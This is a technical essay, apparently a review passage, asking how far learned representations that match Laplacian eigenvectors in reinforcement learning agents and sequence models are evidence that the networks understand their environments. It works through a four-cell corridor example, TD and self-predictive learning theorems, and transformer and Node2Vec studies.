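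Gomez and colleagues prove that, if no eigenvalue repeats and b is large enough, the correctly ordered eigenvectors are the only stable resting point. In the main experiment they trained networks with eleven outputs on a million transitions in each of 12 grid environments, repeating each run with 60 random seeds. With coordinates as input, the new objective came close to the true eigenvectors in every grid except GridRoomSym-4. If the name means that the grid's rooms are symmetric, repeated eigenvalues may be the reason, since no loss can then single out one set of eigenvectors. The new objective's advantage over generalised graph drawing was statistically significant in nine grids. The older loss failed completely in the two smallest mazes, even with the penalty strength that had worked best for it elsewhere. The new objective's eigenvalue estimates were also consistently more accurate than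 those of an earlier method based on sampling.

### Why a trained match is weak evidence of understanding

Each of these losses is lowest when the outputs match the eigenvectors, or at least span the same subspace, so a good optimiser with a large enough network and enough data will produce a match. The match is about equally likely whether the network understands its environment or has merely minimised its loss, so it is little evidence of understanding. It mostly provides information about the optimiser, the network's capacity and how much of the environment the data covered.

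In the table of similarities, changing a few coefficients in the loss raised the GridRoom score from about 0.24 to 0.99. That increase seems a poor reason to conclude that the second network understood the rooms four times as well.

*DROGO* (Tse and Machado, 2026) adapts graph drawing to learn a different target, an eigenvector that takes rewards into account. For states with negative rewards r(s), it adds the term Σₛ exp(−r(s)/τ)u(s)² to the energy, where τ is a constant. The weight on u(s)² is large where the reward is very negative, so training drives u towards zero there. On a ring with a low-reward stretch, the resulting eigenvector distinguishes that stretch from the rest of the ring, while the leading eigenvector of the successor representation does not. A researcher who found this pattern in a trained network without knowing the loss might conclude that the network had worked out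 which places to avoid, when the added term in the loss produced the pattern.

This argument shows only that the match adds little to what one could have predicted from the loss and the training data. Even that prediction can take more than knowing what the loss was written for, because some losses have the eigenvectors as their solution without mentioning them. The network may still have information about its environment, since all of a trained network's abilities come from some loss, including those someone trained for deliberately. But anyone who cites a trained match as evidence of understanding has to point to something beyond the match itself.

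### Global structure from single transitions

One defence is that the network receives little information about the environment. Its training data are separate pairs of successive states, with no map or list of walls. In some experiments, the input doesn't show the walls at all. Shehmar and colleagues, for example, used images that contain only a blurred dot at the agent's position. Two dots on either side of a wall look nearly the same, but the network must learn to give them different outputs if the way round is long, which no single transition shows.

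This establishes that the network has encoded connectivity, which is a substantive result because the information was spread over many thousands of samples and is absent from any one input. But a very simple procedure can assemble a global pattern from local comparisons. One such procedure starts with 1 in the first cell of the corridor and 0 in the others, then subtracts the average so that the numbers sum to zero. It then repeatedly replaces each cell's number with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour's, counting an end cell as its own neighbour at the wall. After ten rounds, the numbers rescaled to unit length are (0.655, 0.269, −0.272, −0.651), almost exactly the first non-constant eigenvector. Each update used only adjacent cells, and nobody would say that this averaging rule understands the corridor.

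The loss is also less local than this defence suggests, because the orthonormality penalty compares states drawn from anywhere in the environment. Without that penalty, the outputs would collapse to a constant.

### States the network never saw

A lookup table could store the eigenvectors of a small maze, but a network that gives correct outputs for new states must have learned something more general. The continuous environments offer some evidence that networks do this. An agent in them almost never visits exactly the same position twice, so a score computed over a grid of positions mostly tests positions absent from the data. Wang and colleagues' similarities of 0.963 and 0.779 therefore show some generalisation, though less in the more complicated maze.

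However, the new positions lie between positions the agent visited, and the target varies smoothly along the agent's moves, so interpolation is enough to do well. The gridworld scores are even weaker evidence on this point, because hundreds of thousands of random transitions with random starting states will visit nearly every cell of a small grid many times. A harder test would be a region the agent never entered or a maze with a new layout. A network whose only input is a pair of coordinates could not be expected to pass, since that input doesn't indicate where unexplored walls are. These experiments establish only that the encoding extends to nearby states in the same environment.

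### Planning with the representation

The strongest defence is that an agent can use the representation to act. Shehmar and colleagues built a planner for this purpose, ALPS (Augmented Laplacian Planning with Subgoals). It uses decision-time planning, simulating possible futures before each action, and learns only from a fixed dataset of past behaviour.

Before planning, it trains a network on the augmented Lagrangian objective and rescales the outputs so that squared distances approximate commute times. It also trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a "behaviour prior" that imitates how the dataset's agent moved from one state to a later one. It then clusters the dataset's states by their rescaled coordinates and links two clusters if the data contain transitions between them, ignoring rare transitions.

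Given a goal, ALPS finds the shortest path through the graph of clusters and uses the centre of the next cluster as its subgoal. The behaviour prior generates a sequence of actions, and the planner makes many noisy variants of it. The predictive model simulates each variant, and the planner scores it by the squared distance between the simulated states and the subgoal in the rescaled coordinates, plus a small penalty for large actions. The planner refines the best variants over several rounds, carries out only the first action, and then plans again.

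To isolate the effect of the representation, Shehmar and colleagues removed the behaviour prior and compared ALPS with PcLast, a similar planner with a different learned representation. In a spiral maze, with a single cluster and therefore no subgoals, ALPS reached the goal in 91% of trials and PcLast in 35%. With 16 clusters, ALPS reached it in 94% and PcLast in 60%. The gap was similar in a maze of rooms and somewhat smaller in a hallway.

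They also tested the full ALPS on OGBench, a set of simulated robot tasks, and compared it with six methods that learn without a predictive model. The table shows some of the success rates, in per cent.

| Task and type of data | ALPS | Best of the six others |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, giant maze, short trajectories | 98 | 50 |
| Ant, giant maze, short trajectories | 92 | 2 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, short trajectories | 62 | 3 |
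| Ant, large maze, noisy exploration | 90 | 10 |
| Ball, maze with teleporters, short trajectories | 13 | 44 |
| Robot arm, one cube | 68 | 68 |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 2 | 40 |

The results on short trajectories are the most informative, because the agent has to join pieces of experience into routes longer than any in its data. It relies heavily on the cluster graph to do this. Without the graph, the ant's success rate in the large maze with short trajectories fell from 95% to 11%.

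These experiments show that the planner uses the representation. It determines the clusters, scores the simulated futures and feeds the behaviour prior, and replacing it with PcLast's made the simpler planner much worse. But the researchers designed this use, just as they trained the representation to match the eigenvectors. They wrote the rule that a smaller distance is better and added a standard shortest-path algorithm. If anything here counts as understanding, it belongs to the whole system, including the parts the researchers wrote by hand. The robot tasks show that the learned representation is good enough to plan with, but they provide little evidence of how closely it matches the eigenvectors, since computing exact eigenvectors for a walking humanoid would be extremely hard.

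### A perfect match can still fail the task

The bad results in the table seem to come from the Laplacian treating every connection as two-way, rather than from poor training. Some teleporters in the mazes can drop the agent in a region it cannot leave. The network still places the entrances and exits close together, so ALPS heads for a teleporter when the goal is near one. A more exact match to the same eigenvectors would not remove the problem.

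Shehmar and colleagues attribute the problem with two cubes to the scope of the representation. Because the state graph contains every combination of cube positions, two identical movements of one cube can lie far apart in the representation when the other cube, irrelevant at that moment, is in a different position.

Giorgi and colleagues put limits of this kind into a formula. They consider an agent that estimates its value function v as a weighted sum of k learned features, and they measure value relative to the agent's long-run average reward. If v̂ is the best such estimate, then

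‖v − v̂‖ ≤ ‖r̄‖ / √(λ₂λₖ₊₁) + ‖v‖ √(2ε / (λₖ₊₁ − λₖ)).

Here r̄ is the reward in each state minus the long-run average, the norms weight each state by the time the agent spends there, and ε is the amount by which the features' energy exceeds the minimum. A perfect match makes ε zero and removes the second term, but the first term remains and grows as λ₂, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, shrinks. Since λ₂ is small when a bottleneck nearly divides the environment, the guarantee is weakest in poorly connected environments.

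The first term comes from a bound on the energy of v. This energy equals the average of v times r̄, and it is at least λ₂‖v‖² because v is perpendicular to the constant function. These two facts imply that the energy of v is at most ‖r̄‖²/λ₂. The part of v outside the span of the first k eigenvectors has energy at least λₖ₊₁ times its squared length, so that squared length is at most ‖r̄‖²/(λ₂λₖ₊₁).

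The actual error can be much smaller than this upper limit. If P is symmetric, as in the corridor, each component of v is the matching component of r̄ divided by its eigenvalue, and the error is at most ‖r̄‖/λₖ₊₁. A single bottleneck then adds little error as long as the features include the eigenvector that separates its two sides. Poor connectivity can still raise this bound, because blocking passages in such an environment either lowers λₖ₊₁ or leaves it unchanged.

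The first two eigenvectors capture none of the corridor's reward pattern (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5). With L = I − P, λ₂ is 0.293 and λ₃ is 1, so for two perfectly matched features, Giorgi and colleagues' bound allows an error of 1.85‖r̄‖ and the tighter bound allows ‖r̄‖. The actual error is exactly ‖r̄‖, the norm of the entire value function. Adding the next eigenvector would remove this error, but the graph drawing losses could not guide that choice.

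## Objectives whose solution is spectral although they never mention eigenvectors

Graph drawing losses are designed to produce eigenvectors. Several standard reinforcement learning losses have other purposes, such as predicting rewards or the network's own next internal state, and their formulas contain no graph or Laplacian. But researchers have proved that training on simplified versions of these losses pushes a network's features towards eigenvectors of the transition matrix P. A match in such a network counts as emergent because the loss has another purpose, but the evidence it provides can be almost as weak as that from a trained match. Trained and emergent matches are therefore better seen as the ends of a scale, with each case's position depending on how far the loss and the data already determine the match.

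### Temporal-difference learning with many outputs

Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates a value function by moving the estimate for each state towards the reward received there plus γ times the current estimate for the next state. The agent can therefore learn from single transitions, without waiting for all the later rewards.

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, worked out what this rule does to a network's features. In their model the network has K features for each state, and each of its outputs, called a head, is a weighted sum of them. Let F be the table of features, with one row per state and one column per feature, let w be the weights of one head, and let r list the expected rewards. TD learning then changes F at the rate

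(r + γPFw − Fw)wᵀ.

With a single head this guarantees little. If rewards are rare, the head can predict values near zero by shrinking w, and the features then stop changing. Lyle and Rowland therefore considered many heads that all predict the same value function from different random weights. Averaged over the heads, the rate of change is

r × (average of wᵀ) − (I − γP)F × (average of wwᵀ).

If the weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the first average tends to zero and the second to the identity matrix as the number of heads grows. The reward drops out, which leaves

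dF/dt = −(I − γP)F.

This equation requires infinitely many heads, a learning rate divided by the number of heads, a fixed policy, and head weights that never change after initialisation. Lyle and Rowland also consider a second scaling, under which a random multiple of r remains unless the rewards are zero.

An eigenvector of P with eigenvalue μ shrinks under this equation at the rate 1 − γμ. For the corridor of four cells with γ = 0.9, this gives:

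| Eigenvector (cells 1 to 4) | Eigenvalue of P | Rate of shrinking | Fraction left at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.607 |
| (0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653) | 0.707 | 0.364 | 0.162 |
| (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0.007 |
| (0.271, −0.653, 0.653, −0.271) | −0.707 | 1.636 | 0.0003 |

A feature that starts as (1, 0, 0, 0) is a combination of all four eigenvectors. By t = 5 it is (0.223, 0.179, 0.121, 0.084). Subtracting its average and rescaling it to unit length gives (0.669, 0.254, −0.286, −0.637), which is close to the first non-constant eigenvector. The mechanism is much like repeatedly averaging each cell with its neighbours, because γPF replaces each state's features with the discounted average of its successors' features.

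Lyle and Rowland prove that with zero reward, and for almost every starting point, the subspace spanned by the K features converges to the one spanned by the top K eigenvectors of P. They assume that P is diagonalisable and has real eigenvalues with distinct absolute values. The corridor violates this assumption because its eigenvalues include both 0.707 and −0.707, but the argument requires only different rates of shrinking, and the rates for these two are 0.364 and 1.636.

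The convergence holds only for the subspace that the features span. Each individual feature becomes nearly constant across states as it shrinks toward zero. By t = 20, the constant part of the feature above is about 150 times larger than the part along the first non-constant eigenvector, so inspecting single units would reveal almost nothing about the corridor's layout.

### Random rewards, other policies and a different learning rule

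Lyle and Rowland analysed random cumulants as a way to stop the features from vanishing. Each head predicts the discounted sum of its own randomly drawn reward function. With infinitely many heads and fixed head weights, the features converge to MZ, where M is the successor representation and Z is a table of Gaussian noise. If the random rewards are independent across the corridor's cells and have the same variance in each, M multiplies the noise along the four eigenvectors by 10, 2.75, 1 and 0.61. Excluding the constant eigenvector's share, about 85% of a feature's expected squared length lies along the smoothest remaining eigenvector. The final features are therefore weighted heavily towards the smooth eigenvectors but are not equal to them.

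Other prediction tasks change which state graph the features reflect. If the heads predict returns under several policies, the limiting equation contains the transition matrix of the average policy. If those policies include every deterministic policy, their average is the uniformly random policy. A network could therefore match the state graph of a policy the agent never follows.

The learning rule matters too. Monte Carlo learning fits value estimates to the observed sums of later rewards. It reaches the same value function as TD learning, but its estimates move there in a straight line, so the error along every eigenvector shrinks at the same rate. Suppose the corridor has no reward and both estimates start as (1, 0, 0, 0). At t = 5, the Monte Carlo estimate is (0.007, 0, 0, 0) and the TD estimate is (0.223, 0.179, 0.121, 0.084). Both are approaching the correct answer, which is zero everywhere,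 but only the TD estimate reflects the corridor's layout along the way.

### When the heads learn as well

Practical agents train their heads together with their features. Lyle and Rowland simulated this in a four-room grid without rewards, using ten features and 20 heads. The feature they plotted resembled a smooth eigenvector at first, then moved away and converged to very rough ones, like the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. They leave the explanation to future work. Finding a match to the smooth eigenvectors in this network would depend on when training stopped.

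Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, studied heads that learn much faster than the features, so their weights are always the ones TD learning would settle on for the current features. Their main theorem is about an agent that predicts the successor representation, with one head for the discounted visits to each state. It assumes a fixed policy, a transition matrix P that is diagonalisable with real eigenvalues, equal weight on all states, and a table of features whose rows, one per state, can change independently.

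Under these assumptions, the d features can be at equilibrium on any invariant subspace of P, meaning any subspace that P maps into itself. However, every equilibrium spanned by eigenvectors is unstable except the one belonging to the d largest eigenvalues. In the corridor with d = 2, six pairs of eigenvectors give an equilibrium, but only the pair containing the constant and the first non-constant eigenvector is stable under a small disturbance.

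The rates at which the eigenvectors shrink explain why. Suppose one feature equals the eigenvector (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which shrinks at rate 1, plus a tiny amount of the first non-constant eigenvector, which shrinks at rate 0.364. Up to a constant factor, the tiny part of the feature grows at the rate (1 − 0.364)/1² = 0.64. If the two eigenvectors swap roles, the rate is (0.364 − 1)/0.364² = −4.8, and the tiny part dies out. In both cases, the smoother eigenvector comes to dominate the feature.

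Le Lan and colleagues describe the theorem as a step towards a proof of convergence, because it rules out the other resting points but doesn't prove that the features reach the top invariant subspace. In simulations with random 50-state transition matrices and three features, the TD features did approach that subspace. Monte Carlo features instead approached the top singular vectors of M, the perpendicular directions that dominate its output. For symmetric P the two subspaces are the same, so here Monte Carlo learning finds the eigenvectors too. This is consistent with its failure in the corridor without rewards, where the target was zero and had no structure to learn. Here the target is M, and a network with only a few features has to keep M's largest components.

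"Spectral" can thus refer to several matrices. In the survey *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) list a symmetrised transition matrix for Laplacian features, M for successor features, and the transition probabilities given both state and action for the representations they favour. They prefer the last matrix because it does not depend on a policy. A theorem about one of these matrices implies a match to the Laplacian eigenvectors only where that matrix's decomposition agrees with the Laplacian's.

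The features an agent learns also depend on what it predicts. If it predicts only a reward in cell 4 of the corridor, a single feature equal to the value function is enough, so minimizing the loss doesn't require learning any eigenvector. Le Lan and colleagues trained five features on several kinds of random reward in a four-room grid. With TD learning, Gaussian rewards recovered the top invariant subspace worst, however many were used, and orthogonal rewards recovered it best once there were enough of them.

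Features can be just as useful when they don't match the eigenvectors. On a ring of three states where the agent only steps clockwise, no two-dimensional subspace that the transition matrix P maps into itself contains the constant vector. Two features trained by TD learning on this ring rotate forever. Le Lan and colleagues prove that all the representations along this path are equally good, on average over random rewards, for learning a value function by TD. A missing match is therefore not evidence that a network has failed to learn from its transitions.

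### Networks that predict their own features

Self-predictive learning uses no rewards. A network computes k features for the current state, a predictor estimates the next state's features from them, and the loss is the squared error of that estimate. The loss would be zero if every state had identical features, the same collapse that graph drawing prevents with its orthonormality penalty.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, identified two conditions that prevent the collapse without a penalty. The predictor must always be optimal for the current features, and training must treat the next state's features as a constant target. The inner products between features then stay the same during training, so the update rule keeps features perpendicular and of unit length if they start that way. Wu and colleagues had to write this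 constraint into their loss.

The main theorem also assumes a linear predictor, a free table of features, a fixed policy, equal weight on all states and a symmetric P. Under these assumptions, training never lowers the sum of the squared entries of FᵀPF. If the features are eigenvectors of P, this sum equals the sum of their squared eigenvalues, so it is largest for the k eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues.

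In the corridor, the squared eigenvalues are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. With two features, the constant eigenvector plus the smoothest remaining one therefore scores exactly as well as the constant eigenvector plus the roughest. This makes sense for a prediction loss. A step of the random walk multiplies the expected value of the smooth pattern by 0.707 and that of the rough pattern by −0.707, and a predictor can learn a change of sign as easily as no change. If one feature is constant and the other mixes these two patterns, training leaves only the pattern that was larger at the start. If the agent rested on half of its steps, all the eigenvalues would be non-negative and the smooth pattern would score better than the rough one.

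Tang and colleagues do not prove convergence to the best set of eigenvectors. In their two-state example, the agent changes state nine times out of ten, and the eigenvalues are 1 and −0.8. A single feature that starts near the second eigenvector cannot reach the first, because the score would first have to fall from about 0.64 to 0. When P is not symmetric, the score can also fall during training. It still ended well above its starting value in 100 random environments, but it hardly changed in a three-state environment that the researchers designed for the purpose.

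Working systems usually give the predictor the agent's action as well. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to one predictor per action. Besides the earlier assumptions, it requires a uniformly random policy, a symmetric transition matrix for each action, and the same eigenvectors for all of these matrices. The best features then span the top eigenvectors of the average of the squared per-action matrices. Without action inputs, they span the top eigenvectors of the square of the average matrix. For each eigenvector, the eigenvalues of these two matrices differ by the variance of its eigenvalue across actions, so action inputs favour features that distinguish the actions.

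The corridor does not meet these requirements, because the action "left" leads from cell 2 to cell 1 but never back. A two-by-two grid meets them if one action always moves the agent to the horizontal neighbour and the other to the vertical neighbour. On this grid, a horizontal move reverses the pattern that is positive in the left column and negative in the right, and a vertical move preserves it, so its eigenvalues are −1 and 1. These average to zero, so the pattern scores 0 without action inputs. The checkerboard, which every move reverses, scores 1. A two-feature network without action inputs would therefore do best with the constant and the checkerboard, the smoothest and the roughest eigenvectors of this grid. With action inputs, all four patterns score 1, so the theorem no longer gives a reason to prefer any of them.

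Khetarpal and colleagues call their assumptions strong and say practical systems are unlikely to satisfy them. They found action inputs gave better results overall on small grid worlds and classic control tasks, but we cannot tell from the agents' rewards which eigenvectors the networks learned.

### The gap between the theorems and practical networks

The most unrealistic assumption these results share is a free table of features, in which each state's features can change independently. In a deep network, states share weights, so an update for one state changes the features of many others. Le Lan and colleagues leave that case open. The theorems also describe continuous change under a fixed policy, while a practical agent takes finite steps on small samples, and P changes whenever its policy does. Tang and colleagues report that finite learning rates made their features partly collapse,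 though the features still held spectral information.

In the thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) found that networks in deep reinforcement learning lose some of their ability to fit new targets as training goes on. She also found that deep agents are prone to memorise, which she attributes to the lack of structure in their early prediction targets. A network that mostly memorises would be unlikely to learn smooth eigenvectors.

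*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes some of the assumptions but proves a different result. Li, Zhang and colleagues write that researchers still understand little about how features emerge under actual neural TD updates. They analyse networks with one hidden layer of finite width and train all the weights together, one gradient step at a time, on targets that are still inaccurate. They construct a family of environments in which the expected TD target is a quadratic function of the observation. They prove that an informative first update increases the correlation between the hidden features and this quadratic signal, and that updating the hidden weights improves predictions more than updating the heads alone. The theorem doesn't show that these features become an ordered set of eigenvectors, and it doesn't cover deeper networks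 or ordinary environments.

### How much a predicted match adds

If a network satisfies the conditions of one of these theorems, finding the predicted match confirms the theorem but gives little evidence about the agent, for the same reason that a trained match gives little.

A match in a deep network is somewhat more informative, because the theorems do not guarantee it there. But it is first of all evidence about training, since it suggests that the simplified equations remain a good approximation despite shared weights and noisy samples. It can be further evidence about the agent only if those equations do not already predict it.

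The theorems guarantee a match when the features are a lookup table with a freely learned row for each state. Lyle's thesis distinguishes understanding from memorising by generalisation, and by that standard a learner in this setting can only memorise. If a state never occurs in training, either as a starting point or as a successor, its row keeps its random initial values.

One could object that this is simply how an agent learns connectivity. A theorem that explains how the agent learns does not show that it isn't learning, just as a complete theory of human learning would not show that people understand nothing.

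The objection is right that such a network has learned something about its environment, but the strength of the objection depends on the task. An agent that predicts the successor representation needs to represent connectivity, because adding a wall changes the correct answers. In Lyle and Rowland's case without rewards, the correct prediction is zero in every state, wherever the walls are. The features align with the eigenvectors only because the smooth errors are the last to disappear, and the finished predictions do not depend on the layout. The match could look equally good in both networks, but it is useful for the task only in the first.

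## Agents and sequence models that come to resemble the eigenvectors

The theorems about spectral features describe simplified learners. Researchers have also found map-like structure in complete networks that learned to choose actions or memorise facts, where no theorem guarantees it. Few of them compared this structure with Laplacian eigenvectors, and most used looser measures, such as whether a network responds similarly to states that are close together.

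### A transformer that learns each maze from its context

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained transformers to find rewards in unfamiliar environments. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens and uses attention to let each token draw on earlier ones. Here each token recorded the state, action, next state and reward from one step of random exploration, except the last, which gave only the agent's current state. The loss measured how well the network predicted the optimal action in that state. The weights stayed fixed after training, so the network had to learn about each new environment from the tokens alone.

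One three-layer network learned 5 × 5 grids, and another learned mazes shaped like binary trees, in which each junction leads to two more. Each state was represented by a list of ten random numbers that changed between environments, so the networks could not recognise a state by its appearance. The reward also moved between environments. The grid's layout stayed the same, but the trees varied. The test tree, a full one with 127 states, was not in the training set.

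To measure structure, Fang and Rajan recorded the network's activity for every possible current state and tabulated how similar the activity was for each pair of states. They compared this table with a target whose entries were

K(i, j) = γ^d(i, j),

where d(i, j) is the number of moves from state i to state j. They set γ to 0.8 for grids and 0.6 for trees, the values that gave the best overall alignment. The comparison, called centred kernel alignment, removes the averages from both tables and then computes their cosine similarity, so a score of 1 means that they are proportional.

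In grids, alignment rose as the context grew longer, and it was highest in the second layer. Deleting all rewards from the context made little difference. In trees, alignment also rose but stayed lower. The activity separated the main branches but did not place individual states precisely.

This target is closely related to a set of Laplacian eigenvectors, but is not one itself. On any tree, including a straight corridor, the eigenvectors of K are exactly those of L − (1 − γ)D, where D counts each state's neighbours. This matrix approaches L as γ approaches 1. For the corridor of four cells with γ = 0.8, the leading eigenvector after centring is (0.646, 0.288, −0.288, −0.646), and that of L is (0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653). On the 5 × 5 grid, the two smoothest non-constant eigenvectors of L have a cosine similarity of 0.997 with their counterparts in K. High alignment in the grid would therefore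 make a match to the smooth eigenvectors likely, although Fang and Rajan did not test for this match. The tree target is further from L because γ is lower and the number of neighbours varies from one to three.

### Shortcuts, straight lines and correlated inputs

The network could also find shortcuts. In two tests, Fang and Rajan showed it a roundabout route to the reward and then placed it at the start. Across 100 sets of random state vectors per test, it took the shortest path in more than 60% of simulations, compared with 2% for random choices, and often crossed cells that were missing from its context. This is good evidence that the network had information about the grid's layout. But the layout was the same throughout training, so the weights could have stored it, in which case the network only had to match each vector to its cell.

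Fang and Rajan also tested what kind of distance the network represented. They trained linear decoders to read the value of the current state from the network's activity, defining value as γ raised to the power of the distance to the goal. The decoders made smaller errors when value was based on straight-line distance than when it was based on the number of moves, even though the agent could not move diagonally. Fang and Rajan conclude that the network represents the grid's geometry and not a true value function.

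The decoding result is compatible with a match to the Laplacian eigenvectors, because in an open grid the smooth ones also reflect straight-line distance. From a corner of the 5 × 5 grid, the next corner and the central cell are both four moves away, but their straight-line distances are 4 and 2.83 cell-widths. Their distances on the two smoothest non-constant eigenvectors are 0.538 and 0.380, the same ratio as the straight-line distances. The decoding result is evidence against a count of moves, but in a grid without walls it can't distinguish spatial coordinates from smooth eigenvectors.

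The inputs are a further problem because nearby states had similar input vectors. In grids this similarity fell with straight-line distance, and in trees with the number of moves. A network could have recovered much of the layout by comparing the vectors and ignoring the transitions, and it would have done this better as it saw more vectors. Fang and Rajan plotted the alignment of the raw vectors as a baseline. This baseline controls for the structure in any one pair of inputs, but not for what a network could infer by combining many.

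A better control is to make the vectors independent, so that only the transitions reveal the layout. Fang and Rajan did this mainly for trees. The first layer still roughly separated the two main branches, though less clearly, and most other results were similar. Some of the structure found in trees therefore came from the transitions. The straight-line result in grids is harder to interpret because the inputs already contained straight-line distances.

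The task may explain why alignment was weaker in trees. In the grid, a linear decoder could read both the agent's position, with an error of less than one cell, and the angle to the goal from the second layer. Blocking second-layer attention to tokens near the agent or the goal harmed the agent's choices, while blocking attention to the tokens between them did not. Fang and Rajan infer that the network computes the direction of the goal and steps that way, which requires a position for every cell. In the full tree, "go back towards the root" is the best action everywhere except at the six states on the path from the root to the reward. The network seems to mark the tokens on that path and go back everywhere else, which requires very little information about the overall layout.

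### Memorising edges and finding paths

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) studied sequence models rather than agents. The models learned the edges of a fixed graph by predicting a neighbour of a given node. Each node has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model and changes during training.

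Their main test uses a path-star graph, in which many separate arms of equal length extend from a central root. Given the leaf at the end of an arm, the model has to produce the path from the root to that leaf. The first step is the hard one, because the model has to know which of the root's neighbours lies on the leaf's arm. They trained the models on every edge, in both directions, but on path-finding for only 75% of the arms. They then tested them on the remaining arms, whose edges the models had seen only one at a time.

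A model that stores edges as a lookup table should fail. It scores a move from node u to node v as Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where the embeddings Φ are arbitrary labels and the matrix W records which pairs are adjacent. Finding the first step takes one lookup for each node on the way back from the leaf, up to ten in a row. If training rewards only the final answer, a chain with nine correct lookups scores no better than one with none, so gradient descent has no signal to learn from. The number of possible chains also grows exponentially with their length. Models with frozen embeddings had to rely on lookup, and they failed.

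Transformers and Mamba, a sequence model that doesn't use attention, both predicted the first step for unseen arms with up to 100% accuracy when their embeddings were trainable. They did so on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, even without feedback on later steps during training.

The model's embeddings appear to explain this. The embeddings of a leaf and the first node on its arm were more alike than those of nodes on different arms. The pattern remained in models trained on edges alone, with no path-finding, and these models reached high accuracy on unseen paths after further training on the first step. The model can therefore replace a long chain of lookups with a single comparison, choosing the root's neighbour whose embedding best matches the leaf's.

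The Laplacian eigenvectors of a path-star graph have this property. If the graph has d arms of ℓ nodes each, the smoothest non-constant eigenvectors are zero at the root and take the value

cᵢ × sin(πk / (2ℓ + 1))

at the k-th node of arm i, where the numbers cᵢ sum to zero. There are d − 1 independent ways to choose them, all with the same eigenvalue. If these d − 1 eigenvectors serve as coordinates, every node on an arm points in the same direction, and nodes on different arms have a cosine similarity of −1/(d − 1). With five arms, that is 1 within an arm and −0.25 between arms.

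The test on the large graphs was still looser than a comparison with eigenvectors. Noroozizadeh and colleagues measured only the similarity between leaves and first nodes, so any embedding that grouped nodes by arm would pass. A graph of 50,000 nodes with ten-node arms has about 5,000 arms, so its smoothest non-constant eigenvectors span 4,999 dimensions, far more than the models' embeddings, which have about 400.

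### Why Node2Vec gives a cleaner pattern

Noroozizadeh and colleagues also tested several explanations for why the models didn't simply use lookup:

- Path-finding practice is unnecessary, because the pattern appeared after training on edges alone.
- The models had room for a lookup table. With frozen embeddings, the small ones learned one using the same training set-up.
- Lookup was easier to learn. On tiny graphs it took two steps of gradient descent, and the geometric pattern took about 100.
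- On sparse graphs such as rings and path-stars, lookup is also about as compact, needing at most twice as many bits.

They then turned to a simpler model based on Node2Vec, which learns an embedding for each node by training on graph neighbours. In their version, the score for going from u to v is Φ(u)·Φ(v). There is no matrix W in which to store a lookup table, so the embeddings have to contain all the information about the edges.

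The researchers compared the embedding with the eigenvectors themselves, tracking how much of it lay along each one during training. The share along the smoothest non-constant eigenvectors levelled off, while the shares along the rest shrank towards zero. The embeddings had 100 dimensions and the graphs had far fewer than 100 nodes, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the shrinkage. On the ring and the grid, only two dimensions remained in use.

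Pictures of the transformers' embeddings resemble those from Node2Vec but are less orderly. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that a transformer learns the same pattern as Node2Vec mixed with some lookup, in which case its embeddings would partly match the eigenvectors. They have not yet measured how much of the transformer's memory takes each form.

### Cross-entropy on a ring

*How Cross-Entropy Shapes Representation Geometry* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for rings. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for prediction, which penalises a model for giving low probability to what comes next. The paper distinguishes tied embeddings, where a node has the same vector as an input and as a prediction, from untied ones, where it has a separate vector for each. When the data contain only moves to neighbours, tied embeddings converge to a two-dimensional solution that recovers the ring.

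A ring of six nodes shows how this can happen. Let V be the table of embeddings. Gradient descent changes V at a rate proportional to (P − Q)V, where P holds the transition probabilities in the data and Q holds the ones the model predicts. An eigenvector therefore grows in the embeddings if its eigenvalue is larger in P than in Q, and shrinks if its eigenvalue is smaller in P. Placing the six nodes evenly around a circle of the right size gives the following values.

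| Pattern around the ring | Eigenvalue of L | Eigenvalue of P | Eigenvalue of Q | Effect of more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| One wave (two eigenvectors) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| Two waves (two eigenvectors) | 3 | −0.5 | 0.141 | Shrinks |
| Alternating signs | 4 | −1 | 0.052 | Shrinks |

The constant pattern adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the predictions. This leaves only the two smoothest non-constant eigenvectors to carry information.

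This solution predicts the data badly. Each node's vector is more similar to itself than to any other, so the model gives a probability of 0.39 to staying at the same node, which never happens in the data, and only 0.22 to each neighbour instead of 0.5. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that tied embeddings cannot represent negative eigenvalues. P has three on this ring, so the smooth pattern arises partly because the architecture rules out the rough ones, even though it does not limit the number of dimensions.

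That restriction is only part of the explanation. On a ring of twelve nodes, the two-wave pattern has an eigenvalue of 0.5 in P, which tied embeddings could represent. The two-wave pattern still shrinks, because the one-wave pattern alone raises the two-wave pattern's eigenvalue in Q to about 0.57.

Untied embeddings behave differently on the same data. According to *How Cross-Entropy Shapes Representation Geometry*, they grow without limit, use more dimensions as the ring gets larger, and have a different spectrum from the data. If the targets also assign a little probability to every other node, untied embeddings recover the targets' structure exactly, up to scale. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also found rougher patterns in models with untied embeddings or several layers, with neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. Adding an edge from each node to itself usually removed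 these patterns. Resting steps have a similar effect in self-predictive learning.

In the two-layer model with tied embeddings, the match follows from the loss, the architecture and the edges, so it is only slightly more informative than a trained match. The ring analysis doesn't explain why deeper models develop geometry when they could use lookup instead. A match in a transformer would be less predictable and so more informative, but the comparisons with transformers have been looser.

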